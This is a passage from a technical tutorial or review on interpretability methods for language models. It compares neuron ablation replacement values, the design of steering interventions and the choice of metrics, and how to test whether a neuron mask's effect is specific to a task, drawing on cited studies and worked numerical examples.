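| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the task need this neuron's output at all? | Yes | Yes |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average on the task | Does the task need the neuron to vary from item to item? | No | Yes |
| Off-target mean | Its average on other tasks or categories | Does the task need the level that the neuron takes only there? | Only what differs from the other tasks | Yes |
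| Resampling | Its value on another item, picked at random | Does the neuron carry something specific to this item? | Not if the other item is from the same task | Yes, and adds the other item's |
| Patching | Its value on a source input that the researcher chooses | Does the neuron carry the difference between these two inputs? | Only what differs between the inputs | Only what differs between the inputs |

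If a neuron's activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the task's items, the average squared distance between the replacement value $v$ and the normal activation is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ for zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$ for resampling within the task. Zero and mean ablation are therefore nearly the same intervention when the neuron's mean activation is close to zero, but they differ greatly when its activation is large and steady.

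Zero ablation is easy to apply because it needs no reference data. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. This objection is weaker for ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero whenever they don't fire.

With patching, the researcher chooses what to test by choosing the prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Suppose the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model handle the landmark, while patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian shows which parts handle the language. The method can't detect anything that the two prompts share. For example, patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will miss components that represent "the answer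 is a country", because those components do the same thing in both runs.

### A neuron that always takes 2.5

Suppose each question in the news example offers only two topics, and the right answer is equally often option A and option B. The margin is the model's score (logit) for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. Three invented neurons all have an average activation of 2.5 on weather items:

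- Neuron D takes 2.5 on every item of every topic. Each unit of its activation adds 0.4 to the margin.
- Neuron E takes 2.5 on every weather item and 0.5 on every other item. Each unit also adds 0.4 to the margin.
- Neuron F takes 4 when the right answer is A and 1 when it is B, whatever the topic. Each unit adds 0.4 to A's lead over B.

The table gives the average drop in the margin on weather items.

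| Neuron | Zero | Mean of weather items | Value from another weather item | Mean of the other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Zeroing D lowers the margin by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, but replacing its value with the one from another weather item changes nothing, because that value is also 2.5. Zeroing F lowers the margin by 1.6 on items whose answer is A and raises it by 0.4 on the rest, for an average drop of 0.6. The other three methods give the same average for F.

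Only neuron E is specific to weather. Neuron D provides a signal that every topic uses, and neuron F helps to choose the option letter. Zero ablation makes all three look important for weather items. Of the four replacements, only the mean of the other topics separates E from D. Resampling within the task would make both look unimportant.

The items that the replacement value comes from therefore matter as much as the method. Mean ablation would set neuron E to 1.0 and lower the margin by 0.6 if the average covered all four topics, but it would have no effect if the average covered only weather items.

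### Missing information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can harm the model. Deletion is the loss of information that the original activation carried about the input. Spoofing is harm caused by the new value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or can conflict with the other activations. If it conflicts, later layers receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and their output may make little sense.

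Each method can create such combinations. Zero is far outside the normal range for a neuron like D. Mean ablation writes 2.5 into neuron F, which otherwise takes only the values 1 or 4. An off-target mean is normal in other tasks but may never occur in the target task. Resampling uses a value that the neuron does take, but that value may be inconsistent with the activations the researcher left unchanged. Patching between closely matched prompts usually causes the least conflict, since most of the context is the same.

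To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which looks for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x;\,a),\,M(x)\bigr)$$

$M(x)$ is the normal model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two differ. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the damage from random values is an average of the damage from many constants. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

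Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. They ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. These results suggest that most of the damage measured by the common methods comes from the inserted value. The percentages may not carry over to small masks, because a whole block's output is a long vector, and an arbitrary replacement for it can conflict with the surrounding activations in many more ways than a replacement for a single neuron's output can.

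Optimal ablation gives neuron D, which sends a constant signal, no importance, because replacing its activation with the best constant, 2.5, does no damage. This result is reasonable if importance means carrying information about the input, but less so if the question is whether the model could work without D's output.

Resampling can also do far more damage than zeros. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the coordinates inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros, 50% with means and 51% with each coordinate fixed at its most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% with values recorded on random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Most of these coordinates vary around zero, which explains why zeros and means did similar damage. The resampled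 values came from unrelated text, so they were probably inconsistent with what the model had computed about the real text.

Setting a neuron to zero can also change its activation too little, as it did for the English neurons that *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found in Llama-3.1-8B. On English text, their average activations are about half a standard deviation from zero and 1.6 standard deviations from their averages in other languages, so setting them to zero leaves them in their usual English range.

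The same explanation doesn't fit Spanish as well. The Spanish neurons' off-target means average −0.01, so both interventions should set the neurons to nearly the same values. Yet the loss on Spanish text rose by 0.17 with zeros and by 1.84 with off-target means. A few of the 616 Spanish neurons could have off-target means far from zero, and those few might cause most of the larger increase.

### Yavuz's capital-city questions

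In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz found a real set of neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that behave like D. The model answered ten questions about capital cities. Each question came after three worked examples and offered two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm".

Yavuz searched layers 14 and 21 by zeroing each neuron in turn and also estimating its effect as activation times gradient. The final set of 12 combined the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. All interventions changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

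| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Median drop in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Zero, in 12 random neurons from the same layers | 0% |
| Value from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Value from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Mean over the other capital questions | 0% |

With zero ablation alone, the set passes the checks that researchers usually apply. Zeroing the set has a large effect, while zeroing random neurons has none. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that their effects add up almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). Subsets that had a strong effect on one wording of a question also had a strong effect on others. The same neuron, number 692 in layer 14, was the strongest for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

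But replacing the activations with values from other questions worked just as well as keeping the original ones. The neurons hardly vary. Their median activation has a magnitude of 2.53, and the median deviation from a neuron's average on the other questions is only 0.12. Setting a neuron to zero typically moves it about 20 times as far from that average. The model depends on the neurons staying near their usual level, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris or any other city.

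The neurons don't appear to carry the answer letter either, since replacing their activations with values from questions with the opposite letter did no harm. A constant signal can't by itself favour A on one question and B on the next. The neurons probably strengthen whichever answer the rest of the model has reached, though the experiment doesn't test this.

A random control can't reveal the problem, because it only shows that these 12 neurons matter more than 12 others. New questions of the same kind can't reveal it either, because a constant signal will be just as useful there. Yavuz recommends adding a control that replaces the neurons' activations with their values from other inputs.

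The result weakens claims about single facts more than claims about whole tasks. All the replacement values came from other capital questions, so the test can't distinguish a neuron like D from one like E. The 12 neurons might respond to questions about capitals, to two-option questions or to any text. Finding out would require replacing their activations with their values from other tasks. A weather mask that fails Yavuz's test could still contain neurons specific to weather, if their usual level on weather items differs from their level elsewhere.

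Yavuz's selection method also made this outcome more likely, because ranking neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours those with large activations, whether or not those activations vary. The ranking can also pick neurons whose activations do vary. In Yavuz's other experiment, on two-step questions, neurons chosen this way were about as sensitive to values from other questions as to zeros.

### Studies in which the methods agree

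In several larger comparisons, the choice of replacement value made little difference to the conclusions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", and used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model did a different task.

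Their main method, counterfactual ablation, is a form of patching that replaces each neuron's activation with its value on the other problem in the pair. They repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with means and zeros as the replacement values. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain and on tasks in the other three domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual: same / other domains | Mean: same / other domains | Zero: same / other domains |
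|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within the domain than outside it, which supports the study's claim about separate domains. But they give different estimates of how much the model needs the neurons. Within a domain, counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy two to eight times as much as the other methods. Han and colleagues explain that it actively misleads the model. In the subtraction example, the patched neurons carry evidence for the answer 1 when the right answer is 3. For the physical-reasoning neurons, the methods that only remove the signal lowered accuracy by just two to four points, so the 14.9-point drop under counterfactual ablation is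 weak evidence that the model can't do without them.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared zero and mean ablation in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They selected neurons for six tasks, ablated each task's neurons and measured the accuracy drop on all six tasks, which gave 180 combinations across the five models. At their main setting, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.86 for neurons chosen with integrated gradients and 0.80 for neurons chosen with RelP. With stricter selection, the correlations rose to between 0.91 and 0.98.

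The neurons also looked more task-specific under mean ablation than under zero ablation. For integrated gradients, ablating a task's own neurons caused a larger drop than ablating another task's did on average, by 36 points with mean ablation and 29 with zero ablation. For RelP, the gaps were 31 and 27 points. Zeroing could produce this difference if it also removes constant signals that many tasks share, but Li and Subramani don't test that explanation.

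The selection step probably explains much of the contrast with Yavuz's capital-city study. Both teams ranked neurons by scores that include the difference between a neuron's activations on two versions of a problem. A neuron like D has the same activation on both, so its score is zero and it is left out of the mask. All three studies measured activations at the input to the down-projection, so the measurement location can't explain the disagreement.

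Zero and mean ablation also give similar results when neurons' mean activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy drops from both methods in seven models. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five of them, where average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, but only 0.54 in GPT-2, where averages often differ significantly from zero. The near-perfect correlations are weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because in those models both methods replaced activations with nearly the same value.

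Zeros and means also gave similar results for attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads most important for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on those problems fell by 41 points with zeros and 36 with means, a difference within the variation between random samples of the data.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score answers for use in training, used zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results. But stability doesn't show that zero ablation is the right method, since zeroing a neuron like D would give the same large effect every time.

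The method for ranking neurons should also suit the type of ablation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared ways of ranking a model's parts and found that gradient-based methods that did well under patching did much worse under zero ablation. Ranking neurons by differences between prompts and then zeroing them tests for an effect that the ranking wasn't designed to predict.

### Which token positions to change

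The researcher must also decide at which token positions to replace activations. Yavuz replaced them only at the last token. *PragWorld* (2025) zeroed whole MLP blocks at every token position, one layer at a time. It contrasts this with earlier work that zeroed MLP blocks in ten consecutive layers, but only at the token naming the subject of a sentence.

Replacing activations only at the last token tests whether the neurons matter when the model produces its answer. The model still processes the earlier tokens normally, and attention can carry information from them to the last token. If a neuron responds to the word "storm" in the middle of a weather report, ablating it at the last token may have no effect, because its activation at "storm" is unchanged.

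Intervening at every position would detect this neuron, but is much more disruptive. In a prompt of 200 tokens, it overwrites 200 activations per neuron instead of one, and each change can affect all later tokens. A loss of accuracy could then come from errors in processing the report, following the instructions or producing an option letter. Ablating the neuron separately at the report tokens, the question tokens and the last token can narrow down the cause. *Concentrated Causal Influence* compares recording and question tokens in this way.

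If the recording step pooled activations from all positions, ablating at all positions is the more natural test of the resulting mask. A null result from ablating only at the last token would be weak evidence about neurons selected for their activity throughout the text.

Replacement values other than zero also need a rule for matching positions. Li and Subramani compute a separate mean for each position, and use the mean over all positions when a prompt is longer than any in the reference set. Han and colleagues discard pairs of problems with different numbers of tokens, because a shift by one token would pair each activation with one from a different word. Neither rule would work well for news items of very different lengths. A single mean for all positions works for any length, but it removes normal differences between positions, for example between the first word of a report and the last.

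### Which outcome to measure

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Suppose an ablation lowers the margin by 0.5 on three items whose margins were 4, 1 and 0.3. Only the third answer changes. The same ablation would therefore lower accuracy more on a set of hard questions, where margins are small, than on a set of easy ones. In the capital-city study, ablating any subset of the 12 neurons reduced the margin by less than half, so the model still preferred the right letter and accuracy would not have changed.

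The margin registers such small shifts, but it covers only two answers. If an ablation lowers both scores equally, the margin stays the same, even if another output now scores higher than both. Measuring small margins also requires enough numerical precision. Yavuz had to repeat the capital-city experiment with 32-bit numbers because the 16-bit format was too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons.

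Loss covers a whole text rather than a single answer, but it can make an effect look larger than it is for a particular task. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, replacing the activations of a language's neurons with off-target means raised the loss in that language by 1.2 on average, which more than triples perplexity. Accuracy on the reading test fell by 4.9 points, a little over a fifth of the gap between the model's normal score (47%) and guessing (25%). On school mathematics problems, where the model has to write out a solution, accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

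Researchers can compute the ablated model's loss against the right answer or against the original model's predictions. Li and Janson use the original model's predictions because they want to know how the model works, whether or not it is right. With this measure, an ablation that corrects a mistake counts as damage. The right answer is the better reference for a claim about performance on a task.

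Free generation can reveal what kind of ability the model has lost. When Han and colleagues read their models' output, they found that ablating language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely intact. Ablating physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A drop in accuracy wouldn't distinguish these failures. However, it is hard to read thousands of answers this way.

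## Turning neurons up: steering as a second causal test

An ablation can show that accuracy on a task falls when certain neurons lose their normal signal, but many kinds of damage lower accuracy. It is harder to push a model towards one particular answer by accident. If the model in the news example starts to label sports stories "weather" when the researcher turns up the neurons in the weather mask, general damage is an unlikely explanation, unless "weather" is the model's default answer when its processing is disrupted.

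Ablation also doesn't control what the model does instead. When Gurgurov and colleagues zeroed the English neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered a few of their 70 English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When they zeroed the French neurons too, it switched mainly to Russian. With amplification, the researcher predicts a specific outcome and checks whether it occurs.

### Three ways to turn a neuron up

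If $a$ is a neuron's normal activation and $\tilde a$ the value that the researcher writes in, the three common operations are

$$\tilde a = (1+\alpha)\,a, \qquad \tilde a = a + b, \qquad \tilde a = v$$

Steering can scale a neuron's activation, add a constant to it or fix it at a chosen value. Zhao and colleagues scaled gate values, which improved recognition of the target emotion by two to three points. Gurgurov and colleagues added the neuron's average activation on text in the target language, while Kojima and colleagues had earlier fixed neurons at their median activation. Fixing them at a high quantile instead, such as the 99th percentile, is a stronger intervention.

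The operations differ most when the neuron is barely active. The table shows the result of each operation on four gate values, with $\alpha = 1$ and $b = v = 1.5$.

| Gate value before | Doubled | 1.5 added | Fixed at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Doubling a neuron's activation has no effect if the activation is zero. It also pushes negative values further from zero, sometimes beyond what the activation function can produce. For example, doubling −0.2 gives −0.4, which is below SiLU's minimum of about −0.28. Adding a constant to the activation, or fixing it at a chosen value, can switch on a silent neuron. However, fixing lowers any activation that was already above the chosen value and removes all variation between tokens.

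Scaling therefore tests whether strengthening the model's existing signal helps. This could make a difference on weather reports, where the example neuron fires at 62% of positions. On sports stories it fires at only 10%, so doubling its activation is a poor test of whether the neuron can make the model output "weather".

Because the up branch multiplies the gate, adding $b$ to the gate adds $b\,u\,w$ to the residual stream, where $u$ is the up value and $w$ is the neuron's row of the down-projection. At tokens where $u$ is negative, turning up the gate pushes the output in the direction opposite to $w$.

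### Making a model switch languages

Languages suit this test well because a program can check the result. Gurgurov and colleagues tested language switching with six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages. They compared three operations on the target language's neurons, with and without turning off the neurons of the question's language. These are the success rates with the largest masks they tried, the top 5%.

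| Operation on target-language neurons | Target turned up only | Question's language also turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Add the target-language average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Add that average minus the average for the other 20 languages (DiffMean) | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Replace with the target-language average | 32.8% | 42.8% |

Turning off the neurons for the question's language contributed 10 to 14 points, so the combined figure overstates the effect of amplification alone. The researchers think addition works better than replacement because it preserves more of the context. Addition may also be the stronger intervention. Once the model starts writing German, its German neurons are already active, so addition roughly doubles their activation, while replacement keeps it at its usual level.

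The test recorded only which language a classifier detected, and the researchers say the fluency of the forced answers needs more study. In one example, the model was asked in Russian where it was from and replied in German that it came from Germany. That answer is natural enough for a German text, but it shows that the content can change with the language.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report much higher success, over 90% on average, using a different measure. Their test gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and compares the probability of the right answer in two languages:

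$$D = \log p(\text{answer in target language}) - \log p(\text{answer in source language})$$

Their Language Steering Shift is the share of items on which $D$ is higher with steering than without. It counts any increase, however small. Suppose the English answer has a probability of 0.6 and the Chinese answer 0.001, and steering raises the Chinese answer to 0.002. The item counts as a success, but the model will still answer in English. A score of 90% therefore means that steering raised $D$ on 90% of items, but it doesn't measure by how much.

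The measure is still useful for comparing operations. Rahmanisa and colleagues selected neurons with LAPE and got the best results by fixing each one at either the highest sentence average (92%) or the median (91%) recorded earlier on target-language text. They also tried setting each neuron, at every position, to its maximum in the sentence being processed. When they steered from Indonesian to Tamil in their smallest Qwen2.5 model, the recorded values succeeded on every item and the sentence maximum on only 1%. This is probably because Tamil neurons hardly respond to an Indonesian sentence, so even their maximum there is too low to help.

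They also found a problem with zero ablation. Setting the English neurons to zero on Indonesian items moved three models towards English on 84% to 100% of items. The gates of these LAPE neurons are probably below zero most of the time on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero would turn them up slightly. With the 10th percentile as the replacement, the figure fell to between 5% and 34%.

To test what the neurons contribute, the researchers asked models to translate from English while fixing the target language's neurons at their maximum recorded activations. The prompts either named the language or said only "the target language". The table gives BLEU scores (higher is better) for the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs-v3.

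| Target language | Not named: before → after | Named: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.3 → 25.0 | 30.5 → 29.1 |
| Indonesian | 0.5 → 26.9 | 30.0 → 30.6 |
| Turkish | 0.4 → 21.8 | 26.7 → 27.6 |
| Russian | 4.8 → 16.4 | 17.0 → 13.4 |
| Swahili | 0.4 → 2.0 | 3.1 → 3.0 |

When the prompt doesn't name the target language, steering achieves most of what naming it would. If the prompt already names the language, steering adds little and sometimes does harm. The neurons evidently help determine which language the model writes in, but turning them up doesn't make the model a better translator or give it knowledge of Swahili that it lacks.

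### A higher probability is not always enough

People usually tell a model which language they want. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested whether steering helps when the model has been told this, using four models trained to follow instructions. They selected 2,000 neurons with the average-precision method of Kojima and colleagues, fixed each one at its median activation, and counted how often the models still answered in the wrong language.

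The reported average reduction in wrong-language output is 0.83%, though the individual results in the table average about 2.5 percentage points. Both figures are small, and most of the total reduction comes from one model, BLOOMZ, whose share of wrong-language answers to Japanese questions fell from 72% to 25%. When BLOOMZ summarised Indonesian news, its wrong-language share rose from 13% to 34%.

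To find out why most answers stayed in the wrong language, the researchers compared the ranking of next tokens before and after the intervention. In Llama 2 7B, which wrote nearly all its summaries of Japanese news in another language, Japanese tokens usually moved up the ranking or became more numerous near the top. But greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token. If an English token has a probability of 0.7 and steering lifts the best Japanese token from 0.02 to 0.1, the output doesn't change. This also explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, since Rahmanisa and colleagues would count the same shift as a success.

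The intervention also affected content. On Japanese questions, 16% of Llama 3 8B's answers changed language, while 37% changed meaning according to an automatic measure. So at least 21% of the answers changed in content but not in language, about as often for the better as for the worse. This suggests that the mask controls more than the choice of language.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found a similar gap between a model's internal state and its answers. They gave Llama 3 8B the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each statement describes. They ranked neurons for each trait by average precision. To strengthen a trait, they fixed each of its top 30% of neurons at that neuron's 99th percentile activation on statements about the trait. To suppress it, they used the 1st percentile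 on statements about the other traits.

The first measurement used a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the trait from the residual stream at layer 16. Turning up a trait's neurons moved the probe's prediction to that trait, with little spillover to others. Suppressing the correct trait's neurons mostly scattered the predictions over the remaining traits. Doing both worked best, and for some traits it moved the prediction to the intended trait more than 80% of the time.

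The model's own answers were harder to control. Intervening on neurons from all layers achieved a success rate of about 50% at best, and the model often answered "extraversion" when steered toward a different answer. Intervening only in layer 16, where the probe had responded strongly, had almost no effect on the answer.

The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers wrote values typical of a trait into thousands of neurons, and the probe read the residual stream at the same layer, before any later layer could respond, so it would be surprising if the probe didn't detect the trait. For the answer to change, the signal has to persist through the remaining layers and make one answer score higher than four alternatives. Even 50% is modest for a mask of 30% of the neurons, which is 60 times the share used in the emotion study. The researchers also used the same 60 statements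 to choose the neurons, set their values and test the effect.

### Choosing neurons and strengths together

The studies so far choose neurons first and then apply one rule to all of them. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* that this misses much of the effect the neurons could have. Their "neurons" are coordinates of attention-head outputs, as in the study by Kadir and colleagues, so the results don't directly apply to MLP neurons.

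One set of steering experiments began with a translation task in Llama 3.2 3B and tested the 16 neurons with the largest effects estimated from gradients. Turning up some of these neurons lowered the score of the correct French word. For others, the score rose and then fell as the steering strength increased. Pairs of neurons from different layers also interacted, and the two neurons in a pair could have different best strengths.

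Interactions arise wherever a model multiplies two quantities, as it does in attention. Suppose the output is $p \times q$, and $p$ and $q$ are both 1. Adding 1 to either alone raises the output from 1 to 2, so the two separate effects sum to 2. Adding 1 to both raises it to 4, an effect of 3, and a ranking based on separate effects leaves out the extra 1.

Their method, DSI, starts from the change in each neuron's average activation between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. It multiplies this change by a gradient, corrected much as in RelP, and picks the $n$ neurons with the highest products. An optimiser then adjusts the strengths and swaps neurons in and out, recalculating the gradients as it goes, to make the correct answer more likely. It never uses more than $n$ neurons. The final intervention adds

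$$\Delta_j = s_j\,a'_j$$

to neuron $j$ at the last token of the prompt, where $a'_j$ is the original change in activation and $s_j$ the strength found for that neuron.

Ernst and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks. In six, the answer is one of the words in the prompt, for example the fruit in "date, penguin, reindeer". In the other six, the model has to produce the answer itself, for example by naming a country's capital. They fitted the intervention on half of each task's items and tested it on the other half, using prompts that give a word without indicating the task. The table shows average accuracy on the produce-the-answer tasks before the slash and on the pick-a-word tasks after it.

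| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 28% | 4% / 3% | 1% / 12% |
| Function vector at its best layer | 57% / 63% | 33% / 43% | – |
| 64 neurons by gradient, one shared strength | 66% / 73% | 53% / 65% | 72% / 74% |
| 64 neurons by DSI | 89% / 98% | 87% / 98% | 86% / 96% |

A function vector is a steering vector built from the average outputs of attention heads that matter for many tasks, and it changes every coordinate of the residual stream. DSI did far better than function vectors with 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available. Between 4 and 32 neurons were often enough, and the results often matched those of a prompt with ten examples.

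Sparsity alone doesn't explain DSI's advantage over function vectors, which aren't optimised directly for the right answers as DSI is. On a benchmark of writing tasks, DSI only matched the competing methods, some of which also optimise, and it needed a larger set of neurons to do so. The last two rows give the clearest comparison because they use the same number of neurons. There, individual strengths and repeated selection added between 14 and 34 points. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) offers some support for individual strengths, finding that in vision-language models a learned scaling factor for each neuron worked better than one shared factor.

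As in the translation test without a named language, the intervention supplies a missing instruction. The model can already name Quito as the capital of Ecuador, and turning up the 64 neurons makes it respond to "Ecuador" as if asked for the capital. These neurons may not be specific to that task. In the writing benchmark, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the sets that DSI found for 150 concepts.

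Using a powerful optimiser to choose an edit also weakens the evidence about where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that optimal edits at random places in a model could work as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that successful edits provide little or no evidence about where the model encodes a behaviour. Their objection is strongest when researchers search for steering strengths that produce the desired output. Setting neurons to values recorded on ordinary text leaves less room for this, but still requires a comparison with other neurons.

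### Setting the strength

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and makes the text incoherent if it is too strong, so researchers usually try several strengths. The best result will then overstate the benefit. Suppose an intervention changes 20 of 100 answers at random, and each change is equally likely to make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The net change in accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If researchers tried ten such settings and the changes were independent, the best would show a gain of about seven points on average.

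The remedy is to choose the strength on one set of items and report the effect on another. Rahmanisa and colleagues used factual sentences and only their smaller models to choose an operation, then applied it to translation and reasoning. The writing benchmark in the DSI study uses five instructions to set the strength for each concept and five others to measure the result. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, also choose the layer using separate concepts.

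The rule for choosing a steering strength should penalise damage as well as reward success. In the writing benchmark, an AI judge gives each response up to two points each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a response with a zero on any of them scores zero. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), which concerns steering vectors, instead finds a fluency boundary, the largest tested strength at which average fluency stays above a target. A researcher could apply the same rule to neurons and search only strengths below the boundary.

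Automatic language detection can't replace a fluency check, because text that repeats one Japanese phrase over and over would still be classified as Japanese. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text is an additional test that takes little compute. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that, for most languages, turning up a language's neurons slightly lowered perplexity on text in that language. It tended to raise perplexity on text in other languages.

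Tests of other abilities can reveal damage that is not apparent from fluent text. In the same study, steering with the matching language changed average accuracy on a pronoun-resolution test by at most 1.3 points in any model, while steering with other languages lowered it by 3.4 to 7.2 points. For the weather mask, arithmetic or translation questions unrelated to news would be a suitable check. The researcher should decide before the final test how large a loss is acceptable.

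### When steering fails

A failed steering test means that one operation, at the strengths tried, didn't produce the intended output on those items. This is a problem for anyone who wants to control the model with these neurons. It is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't normally use them, and it doesn't invalidate an ablation result.

The intervention may have barely changed the neurons' activations, as when a researcher multiplies values that are close to zero. It may also have had the wrong sign. The leading "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues found acts through negative activations, so fixing it at a high positive value would make the model less likely to name the capital.

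Even when a steering push arrives, other parts of the model can offset it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics, where several layers write the sign along a shared direction. If steering misses some of these layers, they compensate. In Qwen, other layers also counteract the ones that write the minus sign, and steering left these opposing layers untouched. The near-zero effect of layer 16 on the personality answers could have a similar cause.

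Some units also respond to a concept but do little to make the model express it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), sparse autoencoder features whose activity matched a concept in the input steered poorly, while those whose effect on the output matched it steered well. If neurons behave the same way, masks chosen by firing probability will often steer poorly.

A researcher can narrow down the cause by checking that the activations changed as planned and measuring the probabilities of all the answers, as Xie and colleagues did. If the target answer becomes more probable but still ranks second, the neurons have an effect too weak to decide the answer. If its probability doesn't change at any steering strength that keeps the output coherent, but another intervention does change it on the same items, the case against the mask as a means of control is much stronger.

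## Testing whether the effect belongs to the task

Suppressing or amplifying the neurons in a mask can show that they affect the model's answers. The researcher must also repeat the intervention on tasks the mask wasn't selected for to find out whether the effect is specific to one task.

### Reading the matrix

The usual design runs every mask on every category and records the results in a matrix, with one row per mask and one column per category. The entry for mask $m$ and category $c$ is

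$$\Delta_{m,c} = \text{accuracy on } c \text{ with mask } m \;-\; \text{normal accuracy on } c$$

The diagonal entries are self-effects, and all the others are cross-effects. With $k$ categories, the self-cross gap is the average self-effect minus the average cross-effect:

$$G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\Delta_{c,c} \;-\; \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{m\neq c}\Delta_{m,c}$$

If ablation has a task-specific effect, the losses appear on the diagonal and the gap is large and negative. With steering, the gap should be positive.

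The gap can mislead because several kinds of effect produce the same loss on the diagonal. The table shows four invented versions of the weather row from the news example.

| What the weather mask does | Weather | Sport | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impairs recognition of weather items | −14 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Causes general damage | −14 | −13 | −15 | −14 |
| Makes the model less willing to answer "weather" | −14 | +4 | +3 | +3 |
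| Impairs a shared ability, such as reading numbers | −14 | −2 | −12 | −1 |

General damage is easy to spot, because the losses are about equal everywhere and the gap is close to zero.

A response bias is harder to spot. If a mask makes the model less likely to answer "weather", the model misses some weather items but also mislabels fewer sports stories as weather, so its accuracy on the other topics rises. The gap for that row is −17.3, compared with −13.3 for the row with a real loss of recognition, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would rate the mask that causes the bias as more specific.

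The remedy is to count how often the model answers "weather" on other topics as well. Let $H$ be the share of weather items that the model labels "weather" and $F$ the share of other items that it labels "weather". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate perception from willingness to respond, combines them as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Suppose $H$ is normally 70% and $F$ is 10%, so $d'$ is 1.81. If the mask lowers them to 56% and 5%, $d'$ is 1.80, and the model tells weather from other topics as well as before. If $H$ falls to 56% and $F$ stays at 10%, $d'$ drops to 1.43, which is a real loss of recognition.

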